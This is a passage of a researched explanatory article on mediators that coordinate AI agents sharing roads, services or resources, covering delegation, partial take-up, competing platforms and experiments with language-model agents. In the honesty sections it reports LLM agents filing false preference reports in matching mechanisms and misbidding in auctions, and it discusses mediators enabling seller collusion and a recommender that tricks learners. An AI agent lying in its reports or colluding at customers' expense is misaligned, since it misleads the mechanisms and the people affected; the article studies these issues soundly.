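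Tolls also don't automatically make the agents better off. In the example, each agent's cost, including the toll, rises from 1.6 to 1.8, because Rogers and colleagues, like many others, count only delay as a social cost. The agents gain only if the money is returned to them. An equal refund of about 0.51 each would lower their cost to 1.294, but it would also reward owners who register fake agents. The model also assumes that a unit of toll matters as much to every agent as a unit of delay. If budgets differ, the agents that stay on the slow routes may be those whose users have less money.

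### Letting the mediator act

Under delegation, agents can hand their decision to the mediator, which then acts for them. It can make its choice depend on who has delegated, which advice can't do. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player that delegates alone. The table shows what a player gets:

| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
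|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player delegates too. If both delegate, they cooperate and get 2 each.

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in any symmetric game, where all players have the same options and payoffs, some mediator of this kind achieves the highest total payoff. In the network with the link, the mediator could randomly assign agents to routes in the arrangement with the lowest total delay, giving each an expected delay of 1.294. An agent that did not use the mediator could take the link and have a delay of only 0.9 if the others kept to the plan. The mediator can deter this by threatening to send everyone else across the link too, which would raise that agent's delay to 1.6.

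But if the mediator carries out this threat, the other 999 agents also have a delay of 1.6, so a single faulty agent that fails to delegate would ruin the plan for everyone. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* makes the same point with agents reserving restaurant tables. A punishing mediator sends all the delegating agents to the restaurant that the outsider chose, even though they lose a lot by going there. The paper's alternative mediator moves agents only in ways that leave no delegating agent worse off.

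When players differ, delegation may fall short of the best arrangement. Davis and colleagues study a setting where any job can run on any machine. If the jobs are all the same size, delegation reaches the lowest total delay, however delay depends on load, while the best advice can be up to n times worse. With two jobs of different sizes, two machines and linear delays, the best delegation can be about 21% worse than the optimum. When sizes differ and delay can depend on load in any way, delegation is no better in the worst case than the best Nash equilibrium.

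A mediator that maximises only the agents' total payoff may also fail to attract them. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator together with simple learning agents on versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When they trained it only to maximise the total payoff, agents sometimes refused to delegate to it, either because their interests differed from its goal or because they could exploit those that did. Adding constraints that accounted for each agent's own incentives solved this. The mediator also had more power when agents had to commit for several steps at a time.

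*Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, shows that delegation can also protect against deviations by groups. A natural class of mediators that act for their users can achieve fair and efficient routing in which no coalition gains by leaving.

### Six language models in four dilemmas

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave with and without such powers. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

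The models played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, a three-player version of the common pool, and two other games. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers are equal, both get that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Each player therefore gains by undercutting the other, until both name 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with the other, who decides whether to share the returns.

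Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players meet new partners each round and see their partners' recent history. In a fuller version, they also see the history of their partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** each player proposes a mediator, which is a rule that fixes what it will play for those who delegate, depending on how many do. The players vote, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winner.
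- **Contracts:** each player proposes payments between players that depend on their actions. The players vote, and the winning contract takes effect only if all of them sign it.

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but contributed to the common pool only about 20% of the time. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more.

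| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Common pool | Trust game | Average | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
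| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation and contracts recovered most of the payoff lost to defection, though these figures don't measure how often the models cooperated. In theory, all the mechanisms except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation equally well, so the large differences come from how the models used them. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

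Weaker models account for much of the shortfall under mediation. Both versions of Gemini and Claude scored between 0.85 and 0.87, while GPT-4o scored 0.24 because it often failed to delegate. The models also designed mediators well, but not perfectly. Delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of their proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and the share was about 22% lower in the other two games. Mediation did worst in the common pool, the only game with three players. It may also do poorly in larger groups, where a single agent can undermine it by staying out.

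In all these games, the mediator played for those who delegated to it, so the results are evidence about delegated control, not advice. Tewolde and colleagues left out a mediator that only makes recommendations because defecting remains the best choice whatever the mediator recommends. For models that pursue their own points this competently, the score without a mechanism is probably the best available guess at the score with advice alone.

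The experiments also included a stag hunt as a check, where advice alone might well help. Two players do best if both hunt a stag, and then neither gains by switching, but a player who hunts the stag alone does badly. Without a mechanism, the models averaged 3.67 points out of a possible 5, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly missed the better equilibrium. Mediation raised the average to 4.71. Following a simple suggestion to hunt the stag would also be an equilibrium, so delegation may not have been necessary, but the experiment didn't test this.

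### Whether to give a coordinating service more power

The case for giving the mediator more power depends on how much better the best arrangement is than an equilibrium. In large congestion games with linear losses, perfect control could lower the average loss by at most a quarter, apart from small errors. It could reduce losses far more if they rise steeply near capacity or if the agents face a prisoner's dilemma. The experiments suggest that capable models would accept a well-designed mediator.

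Changing the services is sometimes easier than strengthening the mediator. In the network with the link, the operator could remove the link and bring the delay down to 1.3, almost the lowest possible, without charging anyone or acting for them.

Agents can reject advice, which is an advantage when a weak mediator has a fault or favours some of its users. An agent with better information can then ignore the advice, whereas an agent that has delegated is bound until its commitment ends. A fault in a mediator that acts for a million agents could send all of them to the same service at once. Tolls leave agents free to choose, but they apply to everyone who uses a service, including those who never agreed to the mediator. An operator that keeps the revenue may set tolls too high.

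The weakness of advice can also protect outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues describe the traveller's dilemma as a contest between two sellers who undercut each other's prices. "Cooperation" then means that both charge the highest price, at their customers' expense. A weak mediator can't sustain this, because a seller advised to charge 5 earns 6 by charging 4. A mediator that sets both sellers' prices can keep them high, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support such collusion. An operator that wants to offer delegation should consider who is harmed when the agents cooperate, as well as whether the agents would agree to it.

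## Partial take-up, rival mediators and repeated use

The guarantee for good behaviour assumes that all the other agents use the same mediator and that the game is played only once. A service for AI agents would more likely start with a few users, share the market with rivals and give new advice every hour.

### When some agents stay outside

Suppose k agents don't use the mediator, and it plans as if they didn't exist. Its suggestions then form an η-approximate Nash equilibrium of a game without those k agents. Write o for what the outsiders actually do and ⊥ for their absence. Kearns and colleagues count absence as one of an agent's possible actions, so each outsider that turns up changes a user's payoff by at most λ. For any alternative action b open to user i,

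$$u_i(a_i, a_{-i}, o) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}, \bot) - k\lambda \ge u_i(b, a_{-i}, \bot) - \eta - k\lambda \ge u_i(b, a_{-i}, o) - \eta - 2k\lambda$$

Each outsider therefore adds up to 2λ to what a user can gain by disobeying, just as each invented agent did, so the bound on that gain becomes η + 2kλ. Lying is no more useful than before, because outsiders get no suggestions and so a false report can't influence them. The bound on all deviations together is η′ + 2kλ.

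If 5% of the agents stay outside and λ is 1/n, the extra term is 0.1, a tenth of the range when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Adding agents doesn't reduce this term, because the number of outsiders grows in proportion.

In the example with 900 agents and two services, suppose 45 of the flexible agents stay outside and all choose B. The mediator sees 855 agents and puts 570 on A and 285 on B. The real load on B is 330, so the delay there is 0.367, compared with 0.317 on A. A flexible user on B could save 0.049 by disobeying the mediator and switching to A. This is about half of what the extra term allows, because outsiders in this game can lengthen delays but cannot make the alternative faster.

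The operator can fix this if it knows how many outsiders use each facility. It replaces each loss ℓ_e(y) with ℓ_e(y + b_e), where b_e is the background load, and computes an equilibrium for its users alone. The new game is still a congestion game and its sensitivity is no higher, so the original guarantee applies to the users. Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025) treat human drivers the same way in *When Competition Helps*, a study of self-driving cars. In the example, the mediator would put 600 users on A and 255 on B, and both delays would be one third. If its estimate of each background load is off by up to E users, an agent's possible gain rises by at most 2λE.

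A mediator that knows the background load can be effective with few users. Suppose 400 of the 600 flexible agents stay outside and all go to A. The mediator can reach the balanced split by sending the other 200 to B. Low take-up also doesn't worsen P-BR's bound, because n in the formula counts only the agents in the simulation. With services of the same size, halving the number of users lowers the bound by about 16%. But in the balanced split, the 400 outsiders have the same delay as the users, so they have no reason to join.

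It can also be stable for nobody to use the mediator. Suppose all agents stay out and play some equilibrium of the original game. An agent that joins alone gains nothing. It learns nothing about the others, because its suggestion is based only on its own report, and the others don't react to its joining. A mediator that measures the background load can avoid this problem, because its advice is useful even to a single user. If 800 agents are on A and 100 on B, it can advise a flexible agent on A to switch, which cuts that agent's delay from 0.44 to 0.11.

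### A mediator designed for partial use

Ikegami, Okumura and Yoshikawa (2020), in *A Simple, Fast, and Safe Mediator for Congestion Management*, propose a weak mediator called CRAB that is meant to attract users before everyone has joined. Each agent uses one resource, such as a train or a restaurant, and agent i's payoff from resource r is

$$v_i(r) - c_i \cdot \frac{n_r}{t_r}$$

Here v_i(r) is how much the agent likes the resource, c_i is how much it dislikes waiting, n_r is the number of agents there, and t_r is the rate at which the resource serves them. An agent reports its v_i and c_i. CRAB, which doesn't consider outsiders, first puts every user on its favourite resource. It then runs best-response dynamics without noise, always moving the user that would gain most rather than following a fixed order, and breaking ties at random.

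Ikegami and colleagues prove their results for two resources. In the simplest case, all agents dislike waiting equally and both resources work at the same rate t. If everyone joins, no agent can gain more than c/t by deviating from good behaviour. This is the loss from delay that one extra user imposes on another, so the bound shrinks as 1/n if capacity grows in proportion to the number of agents, n. P-BR's bound shrinks only as the fourth root of 1/n. CRAB needs no noise in this setting because it only moves users away from the more popular resource until the two balance, and one false report hardly changes where it stops. The proof doesn't cover games like the choice between two data formats, and CRAB doesn't give the reports differential privacy.

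The second result concerns what Ikegami and colleagues call safe participation. If outsiders always go to their favourite resource and all users behave well, an outsider never loses by joining, even when few others have joined.

However, this can't hold for every mix of users and outsiders. Suppose ten users slightly prefer A, 100 outsiders prefer B, and one more agent slightly prefers A. If that agent stays out, it shares A with five users. If it joins, CRAB divides the 11 users 6 to 5 and has a 5 in 11 chance of sending the agent to B, which has 105 agents including the outsiders. The result is much more plausible when outsiders and users have similar tastes, because outsiders then crowd the same resource CRAB moves its users away from.

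In simulations with up to ten resources, no outsider lost by joining, and the share of outsiders that strictly gained rose with take-up and with the size of the market. Users' gains from deviating stayed below the highest c divided by the lowest t, the limit suggested by the two-resource theorem. With 500 agents and five resources, CRAB took 0.06 seconds, while P-BR took almost eight minutes.

Ikegami and colleagues expected people to find it hard to report how much they dislike waiting. AI agents could report this easily for their users, but only if the users' instructions include it.

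### Mediators that compete

When two mediators each advise half of the n agents, each mediator's users are outsiders to the other. If each mediator ignores the other's users and λ is 1/n, the term 2kλ equals 1 and the guarantee is empty.

Knowing the rival's load helps only if the mediators don't react at the same time. Suppose A has 800 agents and B has 100, and each mediator has half of the users on each service. Each calculates that it can balance the loads by moving 200 of its own users from A to B. If both do this at once, A ends up with 400 agents and B with 500, so the delay is 0.22 on A and 0.56 on B. They can avoid this by taking turns, as P-BR's simulated agents do.

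Rival mediators may also have their own aims. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) models navigation platforms that each try to minimise the total travel cost of their own users. Traffic is a continuous flow, and users can't switch platforms. Each platform chooses a probability distribution over ways to divide its users among the routes, and tells each user only their own route. Users follow the advice unless they expect to save more than a fixed tolerance by ignoring it, and this tolerance plays the same role as η. In a fragmented obedient equilibrium, no platform can lower its users' total cost by switching to other advice that they would still follow. All users have the same origin and destination, so they have nothing to report and can't lie.

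Wang and Anastasopoulos computed such equilibria on a Braess network, where an extra link slows everyone down. The cost of each of the two congestible roads equals its share of the traffic, the two fixed roads cost 0.75 each, and the extra link is free. The table shows the average cost when the platforms are of equal size. The zero-tolerance row comes from the standard equilibrium calculation, and the other rows are the computed results.

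| Tolerance | One pooled mediator | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.39 |

The lowest possible cost is 1.25, reached when traffic splits evenly between the two old routes and none uses the link. With a tolerance of 0.25, the cost is 5.6% above this minimum with four platforms and 11.1% above it with eight. These gaps remain at a tolerance of 1, when users follow whatever advice they are given.

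A short calculation explains the gaps. When a platform sends one more user down a congestible road, it counts the extra delay to its own users but not to its rivals' users. If K equal platforms face obedient users and x is the share of traffic on each congestible road, a platform sees no benefit in moving users on or off the link when

$$x\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right) = 0.75$$

This gives x = 0.5 for two platforms, 0.6 for four and 0.67 for eight. The two-platform result is the best possible arrangement. The average cost is 2x² + 1.5(1 − x), which gives the last row of the table. As the number of platforms grows, the average cost rises back toward 1.50, the same as with no advice.

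All the improvement over 1.50 depends on users who accept advice against their own interest. To reach 1.25, users on the old routes must each pass up a saving of 0.25. Wang and Anastasopoulos also caution that one network doesn't show how the number of mediators affects costs in general.

### Can competition make traffic efficient?

Geffner and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that efficient traffic requires several competing planners. They study a network with two parallel roads. The slow road always takes 1 unit of time, and the fast road takes a time equal to the share of traffic on it. Selfish drivers all take the fast road, so everyone's trip takes 1. An even split gives the lowest average time, 0.75, but anyone on the slow road could then save 0.5 by switching.

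The cars make the same trip every day, and their planners use the following strategy:

1. Each planner sends half its cars down each road and rotates them, so that every car takes its turn on the slow road.
2. If too many cars use the fast road, all the planners switch for a while to what would be best for their own cars in a single day, given what the others do.
3. They then return to the even split. Further violations add more days of punishment.

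With four equal planners, the selfish arrangement puts 80% of traffic on the fast road, and a punishment lasts 12 days. Cars that leave the slow road save at most 0.5 that day. During the punishment, even the fast road costs 0.8, worse than the usual average of 0.75. If the cars and planners care enough about the future, they don't benefit from breaking the rules.

With two planners, the threat is too weak. Each planner has many cars of its own to protect, so at most two thirds of traffic uses the fast road even during a punishment. A car that took the fast road every day would therefore have a travel time of at most 0.67, which is shorter than if it obeyed. Geffner and colleagues prove that the strategy works if every planner has less than a quarter of the traffic. No strategy works if there are only two planners or if one planner has more than half of the traffic. These limits assume a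 ban on collective punishments, so no planner may choose routes that hurt every planner, including itself. Without the ban, a single planner could threaten to send everyone down the fast road. Geffner and colleagues conjecture that similar limits exist in other networks.

The two papers differ mainly in why users obey. In Wang and Anastasopoulos's model, users tolerate a small loss whatever happens later, so rivalry between mediators only does harm. In Geffner and colleagues' model, users obey because disobedience leads to worse traffic on later days, and rivalry makes that threat credible. The daily game therefore works only if players are patient and planners can detect violations, conditions that don't matter when the game is played only once.

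Detecting violations is a serious problem when agents act independently. The model considers violations by groups large enough to affect the flow. Suppose instead that a million agents each have a one-in-a-million chance per day of taking the wrong road by mistake. At least one will do so on 63% of days, so planners that punish every mistake for 12 days would almost never stop punishing. If they ignore small violations, a single agent can take the fast road every day without consequences. Agents may also not be patient, because an AI agent may exist for only one job. Its owner would then have to care about later days instead.

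### Advice every hour

A weak mediator's guarantee can hold in every round of repeated use without threats. This requires each round to be a separate game, in which the mediator uses only the current reports and fresh noise, and the other agents behave well whatever happened before. A lie then has no effect on later rounds, and the single-round theorem applies each time. What agents learned about each other's types in earlier rounds doesn't matter, because the equilibrium is ex-post.

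But the possible gains add up over repeated rounds. An agent that can gain up to 0.072 per round can gain up to 72 over 1,000 rounds, and it has 1,000 chances to discover which lies work. It may therefore find it worthwhile to search for a profitable lie, even if it wouldn't do so in a single game.

Privacy losses also add up when an agent's type stays the same. Somebody who collects the other agents' suggestions over many rounds can gradually learn about that type, even if each round reveals very little. Kearns and colleagues give a standard formula for the privacy parameter after T rounds:

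$$\varepsilon_T = \varepsilon\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta')} + T\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

where δ′ is an additional allowance for rare events. With ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.001, ε_T is about 1.3 after 1,000 rounds. An owner with confidential instructions might then have a reason to lie or stay out that has nothing to do with congestion.

This loss of secrecy doesn't increase the gain from lying about congestion if each round is separate, but it does if the mediator carries information forward, for example by starting each simulation from the previous hour's suggestions. A lie can then influence the other agents' suggestions in later rounds, so ε_T replaces ε in the bound on the gain from lying, and at 1.3 the bound is useless. Ikegami and colleagues suggest letting CRAB estimate preferences from past use so people don't have to report them. With P-BR, this would weaken the incentive to be honest.

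### Agents that learn from results

The theorem also assumes that all the other agents keep behaving well, but agents that learn by trial and error may not. Such an agent sometimes ignores the mediator's advice to see what happens, then repeats whatever worked. If many agents do this, the loads no longer match the mediator's plan, and each agent learns from results distorted by the others' experiments.

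Some simple learners are easy to steer with advice alone. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) simulated 100 to 900 Q-learners on a Braess network. Each Q-learner keeps a table of estimated values for every combination of signal and action. It usually picks the action with the best estimate for the signal it receives, then updates that estimate. The recommender's choice of signal therefore determines which row of the table each agent consults. Well-chosen signals brought the agents close to the best arrangement, even though taking the network's extra link was always the best choice for each of them. Having more possible signals made this easier. Sending an agent the same signal every time had no effect.

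This gets around the limits of honest advice by exploiting the learners' mistakes. The recommender has to know every agent's table, and it works by "tricking" agents into believing the link is slower than it is. Carissimo and colleagues suspect it would fail with no-regret learners, agents whose average results end up at least as good as those of any single fixed action. An AI agent that can calculate its own delay would probably be hard to trick too. Owners would also have good reason to distrust such a service.

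No-regret learners can stay in a bad equilibrium indefinitely. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) considers two players who do best if they choose the same option, as with the data formats. If both always choose A, neither has any regret, even if both would be better off choosing B. A mediator can draw them away from A by paying them to choose B, but they may return to A when the money runs out. The paper proves that no fixed total budget can guarantee the move to B, so advice without payments can't guarantee it either.

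A total budget that grows over time is enough to steer the players toward the target, even if the average payment shrinks to zero. The mediator promises payments like those in *K-Implementation*. Each player who chooses the target action gets a small bonus, plus 1 if any other player hasn't chosen it. Once everyone chooses it, the mediator pays only the bonuses. After T rounds, both the average payment and the distance from the target are on the order of T^{−1/4}. The method is risky with many agents, because if one of 900 has a fault and never chooses the target action, the mediator owes each of the others more than 1 in every round.

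Zhang and colleagues' mediator must know what the players want. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, remove this requirement. Their mediator knows the possible actions and its own goal, but it has to infer the players' preferences from what they do. It offers one player a payment for an action and pays the other players to keep to particular actions. If the player takes the action at least three quarters of the time, the payment was large enough to make up for any better alternative, and if at most a quarter of the time, it was too small. By testing two payments at a time, the mediator narrows down the player's preference between actions. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

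The mediator then computes the equilibrium it prefers and steers the players there with recommendations and payments. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the distance from that equilibrium shrinks as T^{−1/4} and the average payment as T^{−1/8}, where T is the number of rounds, so halving the average payment takes about 256 times as many rounds.

This replaces reports with observed choices, but players could also mislead the mediator through their choices, for example by turning down a payment now in the hope of a larger one later. The no-regret assumption largely rules this out, since a player that kept turning down good offers would build up regret. The mediator also attaches labels to groups of rounds, and the players must learn separately under each label. It isn't clear that AI agents would do so.

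This isn't a weak mediator, because it pays. It is also impractical for large games, because the number of rounds it needs for learning grows with the number of combinations of everyone's actions. In the two-service example, the 600 flexible agents alone have 2^600 combinations. A weak mediator can instead ask each agent which services it can use.

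## What experiments show about AI agents, honest reports and advice

The theorem limits what an agent could gain by lying or disobeying, but it doesn't predict what an AI agent will do. A coordinator would want to know whether agents can share a resource well without help, whether they report honestly when lying might benefit them, and whether they follow suggestions they are free to ignore. No published experiment appears to test all three together using a mediator that collects reports from AI agents and privately sends each one a suggestion. Researchers have studied these questions separately, often with small or older models.

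### Sharing a resource without help

AI agents would have little use for a mediator if they found the equilibrium by themselves. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini a daily choice between two identical roads. A road with n of the N agents on it takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so when the agents split evenly, every trip takes 60 minutes and no agent gains by switching. Each agent knew the rules, the roads it had taken on the last five days and how long those trips took.

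The agents did almost as badly as they could. In one run, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other. All 29 then switched while 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 agents shared a road the next day. Across the runs, about 99% of agents changed roads every morning and the average trip took 96 minutes. If each agent had chosen a road by tossing a coin, the average would have been about 61 minutes. The agents did badly because they all reacted to the same congestion at the same moment, instead of taking turns as P-BR's simulated agents do.

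Other route-choice experiments have had mixed results on whether agents reach a stable pattern. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents chose between two routes for 20 days and ended up with equal travel times on both. Sun and Li's review in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) says that agents in *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* (2024) were still switching between two identical routes after a long time. Sun and Li got stable results by having the language model name only which routes to use more often, while a fixed rule shifted the probabilities in steps that shrank over time. This came close to equilibrium on three test networks. When the language model set the probabilities itself, the traffic kept fluctuating.

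How agents see past results also strongly affects their choices. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 GPT-4o agents play two routing games for 40 rounds. In the first game, an equilibrium splits the agents evenly between two routes. The emptier route had on average only about 15% of the agents when they saw a full transcript of earlier rounds, and about 40% when they saw a short summary instead.

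The second game added a free link of the kind Braess described. An agent never does worse by taking the link, but when all 18 agents take it, each pays 360, compared with 300 without the link. The average number of agents on the link ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, depending on how Goodyear and colleagues presented the history of play. It was highest when each agent saw a summary of its own choices and how much it could have saved each time. People who had played the same game in an earlier laboratory study averaged 14.8. Agents that missed the equilibrium, in which all 18 take the link, were generally better off.

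These experiments test one premise of the theorem, that an agent will choose an action close to its best reply if it has the information to find one. They suggest that agents need this information in a form they can use. But the agents received no suggestions and had no private types to report, so the experiments don't test the rest of the theorem.

### When capacity is scarce

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents competing for a resource with room for C of them, where C ran from 1 to 6. The agents used six different language models, none with more than 410 million parameters, and knew neither C nor the number of agents. Each model predicted the next number in a record of past demand rather than reasoning in words, and outside code turned the prediction into a probability of trying to use the resource. Some versions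 added learning, and one also let agents form groups. Johnson ran each version with different models 20 times at every value of C, for 500 rounds per run.

With learning and groups, demand exceeded capacity in 91.5% of rounds when C was 1. When C was below about half of N, a benchmark in which each agent tries with probability C/N performed best. Above that point, the learning agents with different models did better and almost never overloaded the resource. Johnson calculated the benchmark and didn't run it with language models, but it shows how much it helps to know C and N, which a mediator would know. For C = 1 and N = 7, a direct calculation puts the benchmark's overload rate at only 26%.

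The 91.5% figure is weaker evidence of failure than it looks because of how Johnson scored the game. If at most C agents try, those who tried gain a point and the others lose one. If more than C try, those who tried lose a point and the others gain one. Suppose C is 1. When exactly one agent tries, it gains a point and the other six lose one each, so the total is −5. When two try, they overload the resource and lose a point each, but the other five gain one each, so the total is 3. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, since no agent can raise its own score by switching. The group therefore scores higher in the equilibrium with overload than in the one without it.

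The scores also jump at the limit, so one extra agent can flip everyone's result. This game would therefore not be large in the theorem's sense, however many agents played. A fairer test of a weak mediator would use random refusals or gradual slowing, and models that can read a suggestion.

### When selfishness pays

Finding an equilibrium doesn't help much if the equilibrium is bad. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies in three games where individual and collective interests conflict. Each model wrote its strategies in words and then turned them into code, so running groups of 4 to 256 agents took little compute. For each game, Willis and colleagues collected 512 strategies per model from prompts that favoured the group and another 512 from prompts that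 favoured self-interest.

They then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude of anyone earning more. They ran this part only for groups of 4 and 64. The table shows where the users ended up. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
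|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 60% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Shared risk | 82% | 57% | 91% | 23% |
| Renewable stock | 44% | 91% | 81% | 15% |

In the common fund, as in CoopEval's common pool, a player earns more in any single round by keeping their money, so a weak mediator could only have recommended keeping it.

The shared-risk game is more interesting for a mediator because its best possible outcome is also a Nash equilibrium. Every agent gets 2 if at least half the group contributes, and an agent that doesn't contribute keeps 1 for itself. The best outcome is for exactly half to contribute. A contributor that stopped would then drop from 2 to 1, because the group would miss its target, and an agent that started contributing would drop from 3 to 2. A mediator could therefore produce this outcome by telling half the agents to contribute.

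Groups of 64 finished at 23%, almost exactly what they would have got if nobody had contributed. Among agents with group-minded prompts, by contrast, too many contributed. This may be the clearest case in these experiments where advice could have helped, although a single agent that ignored it would leave everybody 2 worse off. Willis and colleagues didn't test advice, and because their agents had no private types, we can't tell from the games whether the agents would have reported honestly.

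### Honest reports

The best evidence on honesty comes from auctions and from matching, where a central procedure assigns applicants to jobs or schools. Many of these procedures make honesty exactly optimal, which a weak mediator can't guarantee. They can also enforce their results, whereas the mediator can only advise.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had agents running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank five places for which five agents competed. The agents knew everyone's true preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. The table compares three of the procedures:

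| Procedure | Can a lie pay? | Honest AI agents | Honest people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |

Under random serial dictatorship, each agent, in random order, gets its favourite among the places left. Under deferred acceptance, agents apply to places in order of preference, and each place provisionally goes to its best applicant so far. The efficiency-adjusted version then reruns the process to undo some rejections that helped nobody. The human figures for the last two procedures come from an experiment with the same instructions, while those for serial dictatorship are less comparable.

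The agents lied most under the Boston mechanism, a procedure that makes each acceptance final immediately. An agent that ranks a popular place first and is rejected may find its second choice already full, so it can do better by ranking a safer place first. The agents often did this, and it often got them a better place. They were mostly honest when honesty was safe, which is encouraging for a mediator that works by removing the gain from lying.

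Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance is probably the closest of these to a weak mediator, because profitable lies may exist but are hard to find. About one report in eight was false, even though many of the lies made the liar worse off. The theorem doesn't cover this situation, since it assumes everybody else is honest.

The harm such lies do to a weak mediator depends on what the liars do next. If they follow the suggestions they get, the loads match the mediator's plan, and an honest agent's advice is as good as before. If they do something else, each can add up to 2λ to what an honest agent could gain by disobeying, just as an agent outside the mediator can. With λ = 1/n and 13% of agents doing this, the total increase is at most 0.26.

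The high rates of honesty also might not carry over to P-BR. In a fifth procedure, top trading cycles, agents trade their priorities with one another. Lying never benefits an agent there either, but most of the honesty rates with Gemini were between 70% and 90%. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that complicated rules may have confused the agents, and P-BR's rules are at least as complicated. Some agents also mentioned the names of procedures and their optimal strategies without being prompted. They may have been recalling textbooks, which cover deferred acceptance far more than weak mediators.

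### Lies that come from confusion

An agent may misreport because it misunderstands the rules, not because it sees a gain. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. With values of up to $49, all four models underbid on average, by between $0.50 (Claude) and $5.30 (Gemma).

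Their written plans show why. A typical plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o planned this about as often whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

A brief explanation made the models' reports more truthful. In a deferred-acceptance task, the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order on average. When Zhu and colleagues added a note saying that a rejection only sends an applicant on to the next choice, the errors fell to 0.2%. A similar note about the auction cut the average bidding error from $3.20 to $1.95, but asking the models to think about their opponents raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. More capable models were already close to truthful, so they had less to gain from an explanation.

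An operator could try the same with a weak mediator by telling agents that their reports hardly affect the advice others receive. The operator would also have to admit that an agent might still gain up to η′ by lying. Agents that care about even small gains might then look for such a lie.

Instructions from an owner can undo such help. When Zhu and colleagues told the models to be risk-averse, errors in the school rankings rose to almost 19%, although an honest ranking was still the best choice. An owner who tells an agent to "play it safe" could cause false reports without meaning to.

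Two smaller studies also suggest that honesty depends on more than the rules. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), the winning bid equalled the bidder's true value in 30 of 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only 1 of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B usually missed by a little, and the right bidder won every time. In *InfoBid* (2025), agents tended to bid too little after learning that they were among the high-value bidders, and too much after learning that they were among the low-value bidders.

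None of these experiments tests the theorem's central claim about reports, because the agents couldn't combine a lie with disobedience.

### Following a suggestion

The closest test of non-binding advice is another part of the two-road experiment. Ezaki and colleagues sent all 50 agents the same message each day and varied what it contained. The middle column of the table gives the average share of agents that chose the previous day's less crowded road.

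| Daily message | Took that road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 minutes |
| The name of the less crowded road | 54% | 64 minutes |
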